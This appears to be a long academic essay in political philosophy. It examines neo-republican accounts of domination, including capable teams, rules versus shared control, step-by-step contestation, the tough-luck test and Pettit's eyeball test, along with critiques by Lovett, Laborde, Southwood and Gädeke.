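Lovett and Pettit accept that Simpson's conclusion would ruin their theory, but they deny that every possible group already has the power he ascribes to it. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, though neither could alone. Even if two of them would each like to attack her with a partner, they cannot do it if neither knows about the other. They need common awareness of what they both want, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They also need some obvious plan, such as a time and a place to meet. In a healthy society, even sounding out a neighbour about such an attack is risky, so most would-be attackers never learn of each other.

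Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a *capable* team. It needn't have decided to do anything. In their example, a black customer enters a café in the American South early in the twentieth century, and all the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back the order. They dominate him from the moment he walks in, even if none of them orders him out. A capable team's power may be narrow, however. People organizing a boycott can affect where a producer sells his goods, but that gives them no power over where he lives.

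The people as a whole can then be capable of resisting an unconstitutional government without being capable of persecuting a fellow citizen. Citizens may know that anyone who stands up to such a government will find support, and civic groups may be ready to organize it. Somebody who tried to raise the same crowd against a neighbour would meet disgust. Lovett and Pettit think the norms that make resistance possible also make persecution difficult. This is plausible when the victim is, as they put it, a random citizen, but less reassuring for an unpopular minority. A people can be quick to defend its constitution and still be ready to turn on some of its own members, and the café example shows how little organizing that takes.

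Pettit (2026) distinguishes two kinds of possibility. It may be *possible for* an agent to interfere with someone, which means that the agent has a power over her now, or it may be *possible that* some agent will come to have such a power. Only an agent who already has the power dominates her. A team of lifeguards with unlimited authority to decide who may swim would dominate bathers because the team exists and can act, whereas a crowd that might one day form on the same beach does not dominate them. The possibility that everyone in the world might unite against a person is also of the second, weaker kind, and Pettit says it should trouble her only to the extent that it is probable.

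Pettit adds that agents must know what they are able to do. If several people could jointly ruin someone but don't know it, they have the material means but not the power. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly the external constraint republicans have always demanded, and that such people are likely to find out. Pettit considers the question of external constraint beside the point. He grants that they may well find out, but thinks this makes domination likely in the future, not actual now.

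If a newspaper published a poll showing that most people in a town would gladly help to drive out a certain family, then on Pettit's account the poll could give the townspeople a power they did not have before. This is plausible because bigots who each think they are alone are less able to act. Once the townspeople know how many others would help, the family is under their power, whether or not the family knows it.

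These replies defeat the claim that everybody is always dominated by every possible group. They work less well for small groups whose members know one another. Lovett and Pettit count a team as capable if its members would all be aware of any wish they came to share and would have a way to act on it. Three masters who dine together every night might well meet that condition, and so might villagers who remember how their last lynching was organized. If so, the slave of three kind masters is dominated after all, and perhaps the Dalit at the well is too.

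If the masters narrowly fail the condition, another problem arises. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may then have good reason to fear them, since any defiance could prompt them to join forces. But they attribute his fear to the chance that the masters will *acquire* a power over him, and say that nobody dominates him yet. Neo-republicans have treated the need to ingratiate oneself as evidence of domination, but on this account it may be evidence only of a risk of domination.

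It seems better to say that there is a range of cases between a group that is poised to act and one that could never get started. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, does something like this. She defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will", because hardly anyone can dominate by personal strength alone. A slaveholder can count on the law, the neighbours and other masters to help him or look away, so his slave is fully dominated however unlikely he is to use the whip. Where the rule of law works, a mugger can count on nobody, and Laborde says he does not dominate the people he might rob. (Lovett and Pettit disagree about the mugger who has actually caught someone alone at night.)

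Laborde places *contingent* domination between these. Some police officers can expect colleagues to cover up the mistreatment of black men, depending on who is on duty and on local norms. A group of men who encounter a woman in a park at dusk may have similar power over her. Such power is latent, and Laborde says it threatens freedom in proportion to the chance that the would-be attackers will find allies. She is weighing how likely they are to *have* the power, which bounded probabilism permits, not how likely they are to want to use it.

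Moen cites Simpson's *Freedom and Trust* (2019), a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit, for the point that the norms behind effective institutions can change, so people still depend on one another's wills. This is true, but Lovett and Pettit can reply that a change in norms would give groups abilities they lack today. Whether present norms protect people well enough to make them free depends on how much change that protection has to survive.

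### How robust protection has to be

Freedom cannot require protection against every possible interference. Moen considers a definition of freedom that requires protection under every possible combination of other people's preferences. Under that definition, no one in a society could ever be free to do anything, because some combination of preferences would always overcome the combined protection of the police, the courts and the victim's friends. Moen also argues that protection itself reduces freedom. An electric fence around one person's estate stops others from going where they might have gone. To make freedom more robust, a theory therefore has to stop counting some interference, such as the fence, as a loss of freedom.

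Moen reports that Ingham and Lovett distinguish two standards of law enforcement that republican freedom might require. The strong standard is perfect enforcement, which would make republican freedom impossible. Under the moderate standard, which they find in Pettit, punishment for interference must be probable enough that people have no good reason to be anxious. Pettit concedes that this is vague and sees no way to say exactly how probable punishment must be.

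Ingham and Lovett also try to specify which possibilities a free person may disregard, which they call "ignorable". They hold that one person is free from another if the possible versions of that other who would want to interfere are ignorable, and they deny that this makes freedom depend on the probability of interference. Jafarov and Huseynli, in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, argue that they fail to show this. The criticism has some force. If a hostile version of a neighbour is ignorable only because he is so unlikely to exist, the hostile version of a very kind master seems ignorable too. A republican needs the hostile neighbour to be ignorable because he could achieve so little, which is again a matter of *q*.

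Even *q* varies with how determined someone is to interfere. A modest fine will stop a landlord who is mildly irritated with his tenant but not one who hates her, so anyone who uses *q* has to decide how determined a person the law should be able to stop.

Bryan considers an extreme case from Gerald Gaus. A former Soviet general keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He has no wish to fire them, and the people within range have never heard of him. Gaus thinks it absurd to say that the general makes these people less free. Lovett could agree, because he holds that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another. Bryan rejects this requirement because someone can be in another's power without knowing it, and concludes that the general does dominate the people within range.

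Bryan does exclude some threats, such as earthquakes, which nobody intends. He also excludes interference that has no bearing on a person's standing as a citizen, and possibilities that would require different laws of nature, a different human psychology or a sudden, unforeseen upheaval in a society's culture. The general still counts as a threat, because only his own inclinations keep him from pressing the launch button.

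Bryan thinks we should ask how robustly people are protected in order to find weak points in their institutions. The general has his missiles because nobody kept track of old weapons or enforced the laws against keeping them. Better monitoring could take the missiles away, and a defence system could stop them in flight. People in a country with a defence system are less exposed to him than people in a country without one, although he is equally unlikely to attack either. Someone who can threaten nearly everyone can therefore still dominate some people more than others.

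If Bryan is right, almost everybody is dominated to some extent, because even without the general, no police force catches every offender. A theory that only distinguished domination from its absence would then give the same verdict on nearly every society, and would not help a government decide what to do next. The theory needs degrees to compare how exposed people are under two arrangements, or a threshold to mark when the remaining exposure is small enough, and it may well need both.

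Simpson foresaw an appeal to degrees and rejected it. He says that domination by possible groups is severe, because a joint attack is always possible, easy to carry out and grave in its effects, and that readers in prosperous, stable countries underestimate how easy it is. They may well underestimate it, but he also calls it a triumph of governance when such attacks are unlikely. Governments achieve this in large part by making mobs hard to raise, as Lovett and Pettit reply, and not just by making people less inclined to join one. By Pettit's measure, making mobs harder to raise reduces domination, even though no government can eliminate it.

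Requiring as much protection as possible could also expose people to a different source of domination. Bryan's remedies include global rules and regulators who can enforce them. The more such a system settles in advance, the less each country's citizens can decide for themselves, and republicans think that people who lose control of the authorities above them are dominated by those authorities.

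## How rules, control and contestation reduce domination

A regulator powerful enough to take away the general's missiles will also dominate people unless something controls it. Neo-republicans agree that good intentions are not enough to control it, but they disagree about what would be. Lovett thinks public rules would be enough, while Pettit thinks the people under a power must share control of it. Samuel Arnold and John Harris (2017) say that the power must serve the public's interests.

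### Rules, shared control and interests

In his early work, Lovett calls power arbitrary unless it operates under reliable and effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned. Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, calls this account procedural and contrasts it with Pettit's substantive one. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, reads it as requiring that people know the rules and that somebody administer them impartially. Suppose that inspectors may close a restaurant only after it fails two hygiene tests, and that judges reliably hold them to this. The owner knows when the inspectors may close her restaurant and has no need to flatter them. On Lovett's account, it doesn't matter that she had no part in making the rule, or that the judges are not her representatives.

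Pettit thinks these things do matter. One of his models is Ulysses, who has his sailors keep him tied to the mast while he listens to the Sirens, much as Andrea has Bob keep her keys. In his reply to McMahon, Pettit says that interference is arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces the interferer to track the other person's "avowable" interests, meaning the ones she is ready to avow, whether or not she ought to. Interference that tracks them only through luck or kindness is still arbitrary. A private party must track the interests of the person affected, and a state must track its citizens' common interests. Pettit regards whether interference is arbitrary as a question of fact. People who disagree about whether a tax is a good idea could still agree about whether taxpayers control the government that imposes it. He now writes mostly about control and less about interests.

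Arnold and Harris think Pettit should have kept to interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider this his earliest and best account, and they take the relevant interests to be what is good for everyone as citizens. Their version has an advantage where people have learned to accept their own subjection. Pettit grants that if a widely shared religion supports husbands' power over their wives, citizens may not be ready to avow any common interest in reducing it, in which case the state has no authority to act. If its authority depends instead on what is actually good for people, the state may not face this obstacle.

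But people disagree about what is good for everyone, so those who lose the argument will feel that somebody else's will is governing them. Lovett also objects that such a theory turns the concern about domination into one about the common good. Even if everyone agreed on the common good, they would still have to ask what makes the powerful serve it.

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines a small committee that governs a state and argues only from considerations that everyone accepts as relevant. It can always defend its decisions in those terms, so citizens have no complaint about their content. Pettit says the committee still dominates them, because nothing makes it behave this well. Arnold and Harris could reply that something must force the committee to serve the public, but then someone has to force it. A panel of experts that answered to nobody would raise the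 same problem. An account of the public's interests therefore also needs an account of control.

### A ruling group writes down its privileges

Lovett tests his view on a hard case. One group in a society has acquired most of the power and uses it over everyone else as it likes. The weaker groups cannot challenge its supremacy, so they ask only that it write its privileges into a code and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The ruling group agrees, since the rules will still favor it. Lovett thinks the code reduces domination.

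A ruling group's code seems to reduce something. If it lets a member of the group put a subject in the stocks but not whip him, the subject has one less thing to fear, and a judge will punish anyone who whips him. But the code fails Pettit's requirement because the weaker groups have no control over it, and it fails Arnold and Harris's because it serves one group and not the public.

Blunt presses the point with an idealized apartheid South Africa, in which the white minority writes down its discriminatory laws and an independent judiciary applies them exactly as written. Lovett had accepted in 2010 that real systems such as apartheid and Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation in the American South, might cease to be *dominating* if they strictly followed explicit rules, though they would still be oppressive. He defends this view by arguing that domination is only one of the wrongs a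 society can commit, so we can condemn an unfair system without calling it dominating. He also argues that if power outside democratic control were dominating by definition, the claim that democracy reduces domination would be trivial, whereas republicans should have to argue for it.

Blunt answers with the example of a gunman who stops a passer-by and demands his money or his life. The gunman has an accomplice, who will hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots after getting the wallet. The passer-by knows this rule and can rely on its enforcement. Yet it would be strange to say that nobody dominates the passer-by, since the accomplice is part of the robbery. Blunt concludes that people can be dominated by the system that sets the terms of their lives, even if no individual can treat them at will within those terms.

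The example is persuasive, although a defender of Lovett could say that we are objecting to the gunman's threat, which we would object to under any theory. Lovett's view also faces a simpler difficulty on its own terms. Somebody can presumably change the ruling group's code. If the group can repeal it whenever it likes, no rule constrains that power, which is therefore arbitrary by Lovett's definition. If any amendment required a two-thirds vote of the group and a year's notice, the weaker groups would gain only a year's warning. And if nobody could ever amend the code, they would live permanently under terms their rulers chose.

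The code seems to weaken the power of individual rulers over individual subjects but leave the group's power over the terms of their relationship much as it was. It may even strengthen the group. The code may forbid a ruler from treating some of his subjects as equals, even if he would like to.

Lovett has since moved some way towards his critics. In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), he says that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might help to reduce domination, which makes control a matter of degree. He also names popular control as one of the three main principles of the republican tradition, alongside non-domination and the "empire of law". In *Lovett*, a German review of the book, Effert gives the example of a husband who might try to stop his wife from taking a job. If public constraints are strong enough, employers can ignore him when they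 hire her. Effert stresses that being able to ignore him is a sign of suitable control, not what such control consists in.

### Contestation, step by step

Elections are the most familiar way for people to share control of a state, but a majority can use them against a minority, and well-connected insiders can get their way between elections. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) therefore wants citizens to be the editors of public policy as well as its authors. A newspaper editor sometimes rejects or rewrites an article. More often, writers anticipate her objections and avoid them. Even when she prints a piece unchanged, she shares responsibility for it, because she could have stopped it. Citizens who can challenge decisions influence policy in the same three ways, and the last two don't require anyone to lodge a complaint.

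What a challenge requires is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that a town council withdraws the licence for Rosa's market stall.

She first needs *notice*. If the council lets the licence lapse and she finds out after the deadline for appeals, even a good appeal court is no use to her.

Rosa also needs the council's reasons. Without them, she can say that the decision hurts her, but she cannot show that it rests on a mistake or a councillor's grudge. Pettit suggests requiring public bodies to put their reasons on record. He also thinks this need for reasons is why a people should not govern itself mainly by referendum. In an invented version of his argument, three equal groups of voters decide three questions about Rosa.

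| | Her stall met the hygiene standard | Every stall that meets the standard should keep its licence | Rosa should keep her licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | No |
| Group B | No | Yes | No |
| Group C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent. Group A thinks the market is too crowded for every clean stall to stay, and Group B thinks Rosa's stall was dirty. But the town's decisions contradict each other: her stall met the standard, every stall that meets it should keep its licence, and she should lose hers. Rosa therefore has no reasoning to challenge. The electorate cannot meet to resolve the contradiction. A council can, but there is no guarantee that it will.

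Once Rosa has the reasons, she needs an impartial *forum*, such as a tribunal, that will hear her at a price she can afford. If the councillors hear the appeal themselves, she is again asking them for a favour. Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues, who found that people tend to accept a ruling, even one they dislike, if they regard the process as impartial.

Then there must be *a body able to overrule* the council. An ombudsman who can only recommend a change may embarrass the councillors, which has some value, but the decision remains theirs. Finally, there must be *a penalty for ignoring the ruling*. If a court orders the council to restore the licence and the council can ignore the order without consequence, Rosa still has no stall. Public protest relies on a similar consequence. Pettit says people need to be confident that officials will resign or back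 down when it becomes common belief that they acted on improper grounds.

A wrongful decision is remedied only if all five steps work. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of a remedy is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If the figure for any one step falls to 10 per cent and the others stay the same, the chance of a remedy drops below 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a government that wants to act unchecked can understaff the tribunal or stop giving reasons for its decisions, without having to abolish the courts.

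A weak channel for complaints also does less to deter councillors, who have less reason to be careful if they don't expect their decisions to be reversed. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have. A council might receive few because it takes care to avoid them, or because stallholders have given up complaining.

Other channels can sometimes replace a missing link, as when a newspaper finds out what the council concealed. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who studied how Victorian governments came to regulate factories and emigrant ships. MacDonagh attributes these reforms less to the election of reforming politicians than to cycles in which the press exposed an abuse, the public was outraged and ministers feared seeming unresponsive. But only some abuses provoke outrage, and few newspapers will take up the case of one market stall.

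Complaining also takes time and money, so it is a poor remedy for a long series of small impositions, the problem Lazar raises with micro-domination. It is harder still between states, where few bodies can overrule the strong ones. Pettit would partly relieve complainants by using constitutional rights and limits on government to forbid in advance the kinds of decision that would certainly provoke a well-founded challenge.

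Under the ruling group's code, all of these steps could be open to a subject whom an official had treated unlawfully, but none would be open to a subject who objected to the code itself. Whether people can contest a power therefore depends on which decisions the channel covers and on how well it works.

Rosa can lose an appeal and still have a republican complaint, because losing doesn't show that nobody dominated her. McMahon argued that, on Pettit's theory, whatever a proper procedure allows in a case of reasonable disagreement counts as non-arbitrary, so the government cannot get such cases wrong. Pettit replies that a good procedure should permit interference because people control that interference, and that the permission doesn't create the control.

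### Bad luck or a hostile will

Many challenges to state decisions fail, and some of them should. For example, a country that needs a prison has to put it somewhere, and the people nearby will probably object. If they lose, they have to live with a decision they did not want, and the state might seem to have simply imposed its will on them.

Andrea could avoid this when she gave Bob her keys, because she alone set his terms. Pettit concedes that citizens are in a different position, because they did not set up the state, they share it with millions of others, and they will never all agree on how to constrain it. He replies that states are a legacy of history, for which nobody now is to blame, and that someone who demanded more control than her fellow citizens have would be asking to dominate them. Citizens can, however, have a system of influence that is equally open to all and that produces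 constraints everyone is ready to accept, at least if they are willing to live with others on equal terms.

Such a system always leaves officials some discretion. Pettit's *tough-luck test* is meant to show when that discretion is small enough. The state passes if people who dislike a decision have good reason to see it as bad luck rather than a sign of a hostile or indifferent will. People resent an enemy who floods their house, but not a storm that does the same. If the state is properly controlled, the villagers can think of the prison more as they would think of the storm.

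In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that a decision can pass the test even if hostility played some part in it, provided that the proper operation of the system would have produced the same decision anyway. Suppose an independent survey picks the cheapest safe site for a prison, which happens to be beside a village that the minister despises. He may be delighted, but his hostility did not affect the choice. The villagers could be mistaken in suspecting or trusting him, so the test is whether they have good reason to think the decision was bad luck. They may keep campaigning against the prison either way.

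Pettit names three powers that a state must lack to count as non-dominating. *Corralling* power is the ability to keep people inside the state's borders against their will. *Discriminatory* power is the ability to pick on individuals or groups, and preventing it takes general laws and independent courts. *Discretionary* power is the ability to impose whatever uniform laws the state likes, and elections and contestation are supposed to limit it.

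The test cannot replace these conditions because it depends on them. If "the proper operation of the system" covered any system that runs as designed, apartheid would pass the test. Under the idealized apartheid laws, a black South African whom the police removed from a beach might reason that the officer bore him no ill will and that any other officer would have done the same, even though the laws themselves were hostile to him and he had no share in making them.

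An equal vote is not enough either. By Kolodny's formal standard, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming no pattern of other votes is more likely than any other. Pettit points out that a country could meet this standard even if it drew its voting districts to favour one party, or if the same minority lost every time. Suppose a minority loses 19 out of 20 important decisions. If each were a fair coin toss, a group would do that badly about once in 50,000 tries. Political decisions aren't coin tosses, and a group with very unusual opinions might lose often without anyone's ill will. But the longer such a run continues, the harder it is to call it luck, and the more the group needs courts or protected rights that do not depend on winning votes.

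Pettit says that a state can be more or less legitimate, in the sense of being justified in how it uses its power, and he allows for isolated breaches that it can put right. The test marks a level of control that is good enough. To the extent that a state reaches that level, Pettit thinks that citizens who oppose its laws should do so within the system. They can vote, go to court, protest in the streets or engage in civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly and accept the punishment, but they should not try to overthrow the state.

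### What a single citizen controls

One objection is that hardly any citizen meaningfully controls the state. Andrea's instructions determine what Bob does with her keys, but one vote among ten million has almost no effect on what the state does, and most people will never win a case against their government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Pettit asks only for a *fair* share of control, he brings in a moral notion, although he wanted domination to be a matter of fact.

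In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit calls for people to share equally in control over those in power. Whether their shares are equal might be a factual question, but deciding that equal shares are enough is a moral judgment, like the assumption of equality behind his idea of a free person.

*Equally* shared control may also be hard to find in practice. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that Pettit overlooks the greater power elected legislators have because of their position, and that ordinary citizens need resources of their own to check legislators and influence legislation more directly.

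In reply to the main objection, Pettit (2026) argues that it was never possible for each citizen to control the state alone. Citizens disagree about what the state should do, so it could not obey them all. They have to constrain it together, in a way that protects each of them. Pettit (2024) groups the means into *disciplinary* devices, which constrain government from within; *contestatory* devices, which let people or their proxies challenge decisions; and *selectional* devices, such as elections. A citizen who never goes to court still benefits if officials know that somebody will.

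Simpson objects that such a people could also turn on one of its own members. Pettit now replies by distinguishing two kinds of collective agent. A *plan-making* body, such as a local council, can work out what to do in almost any situation, while a *plan-taking* team has ready-made plans for only a limited range. The people are a plan-taking team. The constitution gives them ways to elect, challenge and dismiss their rulers, but no plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers jointly prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to launch a joint attack on cyclists.

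Kolodny replies that the people could have someone persecuted without coordinating, if they just stopped checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit calls this a bad argument, because stopping together also takes coordination. In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects who keep a despot in power by obeying him could bring him down by ceasing to obey. But each is afraid to stop alone, and they have no plan for stopping together.

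The comparison is less reassuring than Pettit suggests. A subject who defies a despot on his own risks his life, whereas a citizen who ignores an injustice to somebody else usually risks nothing. A check on the state can therefore lapse without anyone planning it, because too few people bother to use it. Pettit could still deny that the people dominate the person they have neglected, but the state would dominate her, since nothing would effectively stop it from treating her as it liked.

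## The eyeball test and other thresholds of adequate protection

Laws, elections and tribunals can reduce domination but cannot end it, so a government that wants its citizens to be free has to know how much protection is enough. Pettit's answer is the eyeball test. In a passage of *On the People's Terms* (2012) that Lazar quotes, people pass if they can look one another in the eye, with no reason for the "fear or deference" that another person's power to interfere could cause. When Pettit restated the test in 2026, he specified that they must have no good reason for it.

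### What the test measures

The test depends on whether people have reason to fear or defer to others, regardless of how they feel. A timid man who fears a harmless neighbour passes, because nothing the neighbour could do would justify his fear. A slave who defiantly stares down her master fails, because she still has reason to fear him. The reason must also come from the other person's power to interfere. Pettit doesn't count other reasons for deference, however good, such as wanting to win a rich aunt's affection or patronage.

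People can fail the eyeball test without knowing it. Pettit mentions someone who learns only later that another person had power over her basic liberties, and realizes she was not fully free at the time. People can also be protected without knowing it. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune just by being there.

The test seems to have changed a little on this last point. Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, reads the 2012 version as requiring safeguards that everyone knows about, as part of a publicly acknowledged status. The practical difference is probably small, because a law against beating servants restrains only employers who have heard of it.

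The test covers only the basic liberties. Southwood explains that these exclude choices such as making extravagant purchases, attacking people for fun or using any land one likes. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time. He also requires that it be *co-satisfiable*, meaning that each person can exercise it along with all her other liberties. A liberty to sign oneself into lifelong service would not be co-satisfiable, since anyone who used it could no longer change jobs.

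Pettit also argues that a society protects too few choices if its law leaves out some further liberty that people could safely enjoy together, because some people will be able to dominate others in the unprotected choices. A country that protected speech and religion but let employers forbid their workers to resign would fail for this reason.

Within this range, everyone must have the same status but not necessarily the same amount of protection. Southwood calls the test egalitarian about status and sufficientarian about choice, meaning that each person needs *enough* undominated choice, and he doubts that these fit together. Suppose labour law protects full-time workers better than casual workers but protects both groups well enough to pass the test. They are all free persons, but Southwood denies that they are *equally* free. If a government ensured that everyone's wealth exceeded a certain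 sum, he says, it could call all its citizens affluent, but some would still be more affluent than others.

Pettit could reply that people can hold a status equally even if they qualify for it by different margins. Citizens aged nineteen and ninety, for example, have the same right to vote. This is a fair defence of the word "equal", but in making it Pettit would concede that the test does not detect the casual workers' weaker protection. Southwood suggests how Pettit could accept this. A standard for judging how just a society is can differ from a standard for deciding what its government should do, and Southwood thinks Pettit mainly wants the second. Pettit could then admit that a society is somewhat unjust to its casual workers and still say that its government has done what it should.

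Southwood also wonders whether people might pass the test by being equally badly off. If some were dominated at work and others at home, they might all look one another in the eye as fellow subordinates. The 2026 wording rules this out fairly clearly, because a woman who has good reason to fear her husband fails the test even if her neighbour has good reason to fear his employer.

Kolodny thinks republicans really want "insulation from encroachment", which would make any partial protection look like a compromise. Pettit says he sees no basis for this, since people can relate as equals without absolute insulation. He also has practical reasons for setting a limit. Beyond some point, protecting people further from one another requires giving the state powers that make it dangerous itself. A government can also finish a limited task, which, as Pettit wrote in 2012, makes the goal of republican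 justice more accessible.

Lazar doesn't see why a state's task has to end. The state could keep reducing domination until any further action would cause more domination than it prevented. That is a natural stopping point in principle, but officials would have to measure private and public domination on a single scale to find it. The eyeball test is cruder but only requires them to judge whether people have good reason for fear.

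### Local standards

That judgment depends on what counts as a good reason, which Pettit says in a footnote is a matter of local standards. He also grants that looking people in the eye is rude in some cultures, but says it stands for a mutual respect that ought to appeal everywhere. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he had asked for "the most demanding local standards", a phrase David V. Johnson quotes in a review for Bookforum.

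Johnson calls the test "hopelessly subjective". He imagines meeting the investor Warren Buffett, who then had $58 billion, and feeling able to look him in the eye as an equal. But the test doesn't depend on how Johnson would feel. He also grants that laws might protect him fully against Buffett's wealth, but says the gap between them would still be unfair. This is an objection to treating non-domination as the whole of justice, and Southwood makes it too. It seems unjust for one person to be rich and another barely above the line only because of who their grandparents were, even if neither can dominate the other.

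The reliance on local standards is more troubling. Some of it is harmless, since customs differ about what expresses deference, and the basic liberties vary with technology and culture. But if local opinion also decides how much power over others is normal, a society could pass the test by getting used to domination. Jørgensen (2018), in *Care and its Constraints*, objects to a similar feature of Pettit's theory, which requires the state to provide only what citizens already feel they owe one another. Those feelings depend partly on the institutions they grew up with. In an exchange about power, Haugaard and Pettit agree that people can come to see some social structures, including private property, as natural and so hardly open to challenge.

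Pettit can partly answer this with the phrase "most demanding". If nearly everyone in a town thinks a wife should ask her husband's permission to travel, but nobody thinks a grown man should have to ask anyone, the town's most demanding standard is the one men apply to themselves. The wives fail the test by that standard. The 2012 wording supports the same reading, since it requires people to be equal "with the best".

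This reading would also have exposed some of the worst mistakes in the republican tradition. Lazar calls its history one of "terrible intuitions" about which ordinary relationships involve domination. Republicans used to apply their demanding standard to too few people, complaining that rulers treated citizens like slaves, or men like women, while taking the treatment of slaves and women for granted.

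The answer fails where nobody in a society has a higher standard to appeal to. If the secret police may question anyone at any hour, and everyone regards this as normal, the practice violates no local standard. Pettit would presumably say that these people have good reason to be afraid anyway, but then the standard is not entirely local.

The test also leaves some people out, because Pettit's theory of justice is about able-minded adults. Jørgensen describes a lonely woman, afraid of dying, who rang a municipal care office to ask for somebody to come and hold her hand. The office refused because hand-holding was not a registered service, and she died that night. Pettit's test would not have given her a claim because, Jørgensen says, it entitles people to look up without fear but does not require anyone to look back.

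Jørgensen takes Pettit's test to set the maximum the state owes its citizens as well as the minimum, so it excludes whatever the theory leaves out. If the test set only a minimum, a republican could fairly reply that neglecting someone is different from dominating her, and that a theory of domination needn't cover every wrong. The omission of children and the frail is awkward for republicans either way, because few people are more exposed to somebody else's will. Jørgensen cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children should have several independent carers, so that no single adult has a monopoly over them.

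### Lines drawn for other purposes

Pettit's eyeball test sets the level of protection below which domination is clearly unjust and above which the state has done its duty. Other theorists set thresholds to decide what to tackle first or what counts as domination at all.

Laborde uses her threshold to decide which kinds of domination to address first. In a 2010 article that Lazar quotes, she says that domination is always an evil, but a tragedy when it denies people basic human capabilities such as subsistence. Global justice should therefore begin with power that could deprive people of these capabilities. She leaves the list of capabilities vague, though it includes health and is meant to be short. Dominating power that doesn't threaten these capabilities is still bad, but it can be addressed later.

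Ian Shapiro, in *Politics Against Domination* (2016), also wants to identify the kinds of domination that should concern us most. His criterion is access to the resources that serve people's basic interests. These include the security, nutrition, health and education that people need to become effective adults in their economy and to participate fully in democratic politics. This standard is more demanding than Laborde's list, and it rises as an economy becomes more complex. Someone who cannot read might manage in a village of subsistence farmers but not in a modern city.

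The three thresholds can lead to different judgments of the same power. Suppose an employer is allowed to sack workers for their political opinions in a country that guarantees everyone an income, health care and schooling. Under Laborde's criterion, this case would probably have low priority, because nobody will go hungry or untreated. Under Shapiro's, it would have more weight if the workers stay out of politics for fear of losing their jobs. Under Pettit's, it is already unjust, since speech is a basic liberty and the workers have good reason to watch what they say. These judgments are compatible, since a government could agree that the workers suffer an injustice and still deal first with a water company that can cut off a poor village.

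Christopher McCammon proposes a threshold for domination itself, to exclude what he calls "cheap domination", the innocuous relationships that many definitions let in. In his example, as Lazar retells it, a man owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles, and no rule controls whom he admits. His neighbours want to keep using the pool, so they stay on good terms with him and do him the occasional favour. By Lovett's definition he seems to dominate them. McCammon thinks the word should apply only where the weaker party could have a legitimate complaint. In his view, a dominator must be able to make refusing worse for the weaker party than complying, for a very wide range of demands. The pool owner falls short of this because, although he might get a neighbour to feed his cat, he could hardly get her to give him her savings or her vote.

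Others have tried to exclude trivial cases by distinguishing needs from wants. Tom O'Shea argues that someone who can deny a person what she needs dominates her, but that the power to deny her something she only wants, even very much, isn't enough. In a 2017 lecture, Laborde gave the example of a lovestruck man who would do anything his tennis instructor told him. It seems wrong to say that the instructor, who may know nothing about it, dominates him. Lazar points out that Laborde could also use the list of basic interests to exclude this case.

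Lazar doubts that theorists need this lower threshold. He imagines bankers with large guaranteed salaries whose boss divides a pot of Christmas bonuses as he pleases. The bankers dress like him, laugh at his jokes and vote as he votes. Lazar would say that the boss dominates them and that nobody should care very much. Once theorists can tell serious domination from trivial, they gain little by refusing to call the trivial kind domination. He also sees some risk in defining domination so that it excludes ordinary life, since republicans have so often mistaken serious domination for ordinary life.

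The bankers are a harder case for Pettit than for Lazar. Pettit excludes deference that people show in the hope of patronage, and he treats an offer that someone can refuse as an extra option. A bonus looks like both patronage and a refusable offer. But if the bankers rely on their bonuses to pay their mortgages, losing one will feel more like a penalty. Whether the boss has power to interfere with them then depends on what they could reasonably expect, which again probably depends on local standards.

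### The mugger and the pecking order

Dorothea Gädeke also limits what counts as domination, but by where a power comes from rather than by how much is at stake. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* begins with a mugger who points a gun at somebody in a park. If his ability to shoot is enough for domination, he dominates everyone within range, including a man on the grass who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, pointing the gun seems to make the difference, and that is already interference.

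Gädeke escapes this dilemma by saying that domination always rests on social structure. In a society that treats women as equals, a rapist can act only while nobody else is around, because anyone who turned up would stop him. In a society that regards rape as part of flirting, he can expect to get away with it whoever turns up. Gädeke calls the first man's power *opportunistic* and the second's *robust*, and counts only robust power as domination. Robust power depends on many other people, such as police officers who don't investigate and neighbours who don't care. The setting can be as small as a school, where a bully may dominate the children who like *Star Wars* if the other pupils and the staff let him pick on them.

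Whether the mugger dominates anyone therefore depends on the society around the park. If it tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed. The women he hasn't noticed are not under his personal power, but Gädeke says they suffer *systemic* domination, because the same norms deny them standing wherever they go. He doesn't dominate the men, although he could rob them just as easily, because the police would take their side. In a society without such norms, he dominates nobody, though he is still a danger to everyone in the park.

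Pettit still holds that a mugger can dominate his victim through a passing opportunity. Denying this does sound odd, since during the robbery the victim is about as completely in somebody's power as a person can be. Gädeke treats a long kidnapping as a borderline case and says we would have to ask why no neighbour noticed and why the police did not come.

Pettit and Gädeke may disagree less about who is a free person. Someone who is mugged in a well-policed town is harmed, but she doesn't have to defer to muggers from then on, and one robbery doesn't show that her protection was inadequate. If muggers in her town operated openly and nobody minded, she would have good reason to be afraid every time she went out. She would then fail Pettit's test, and Gädeke would say that the muggers dominate her.

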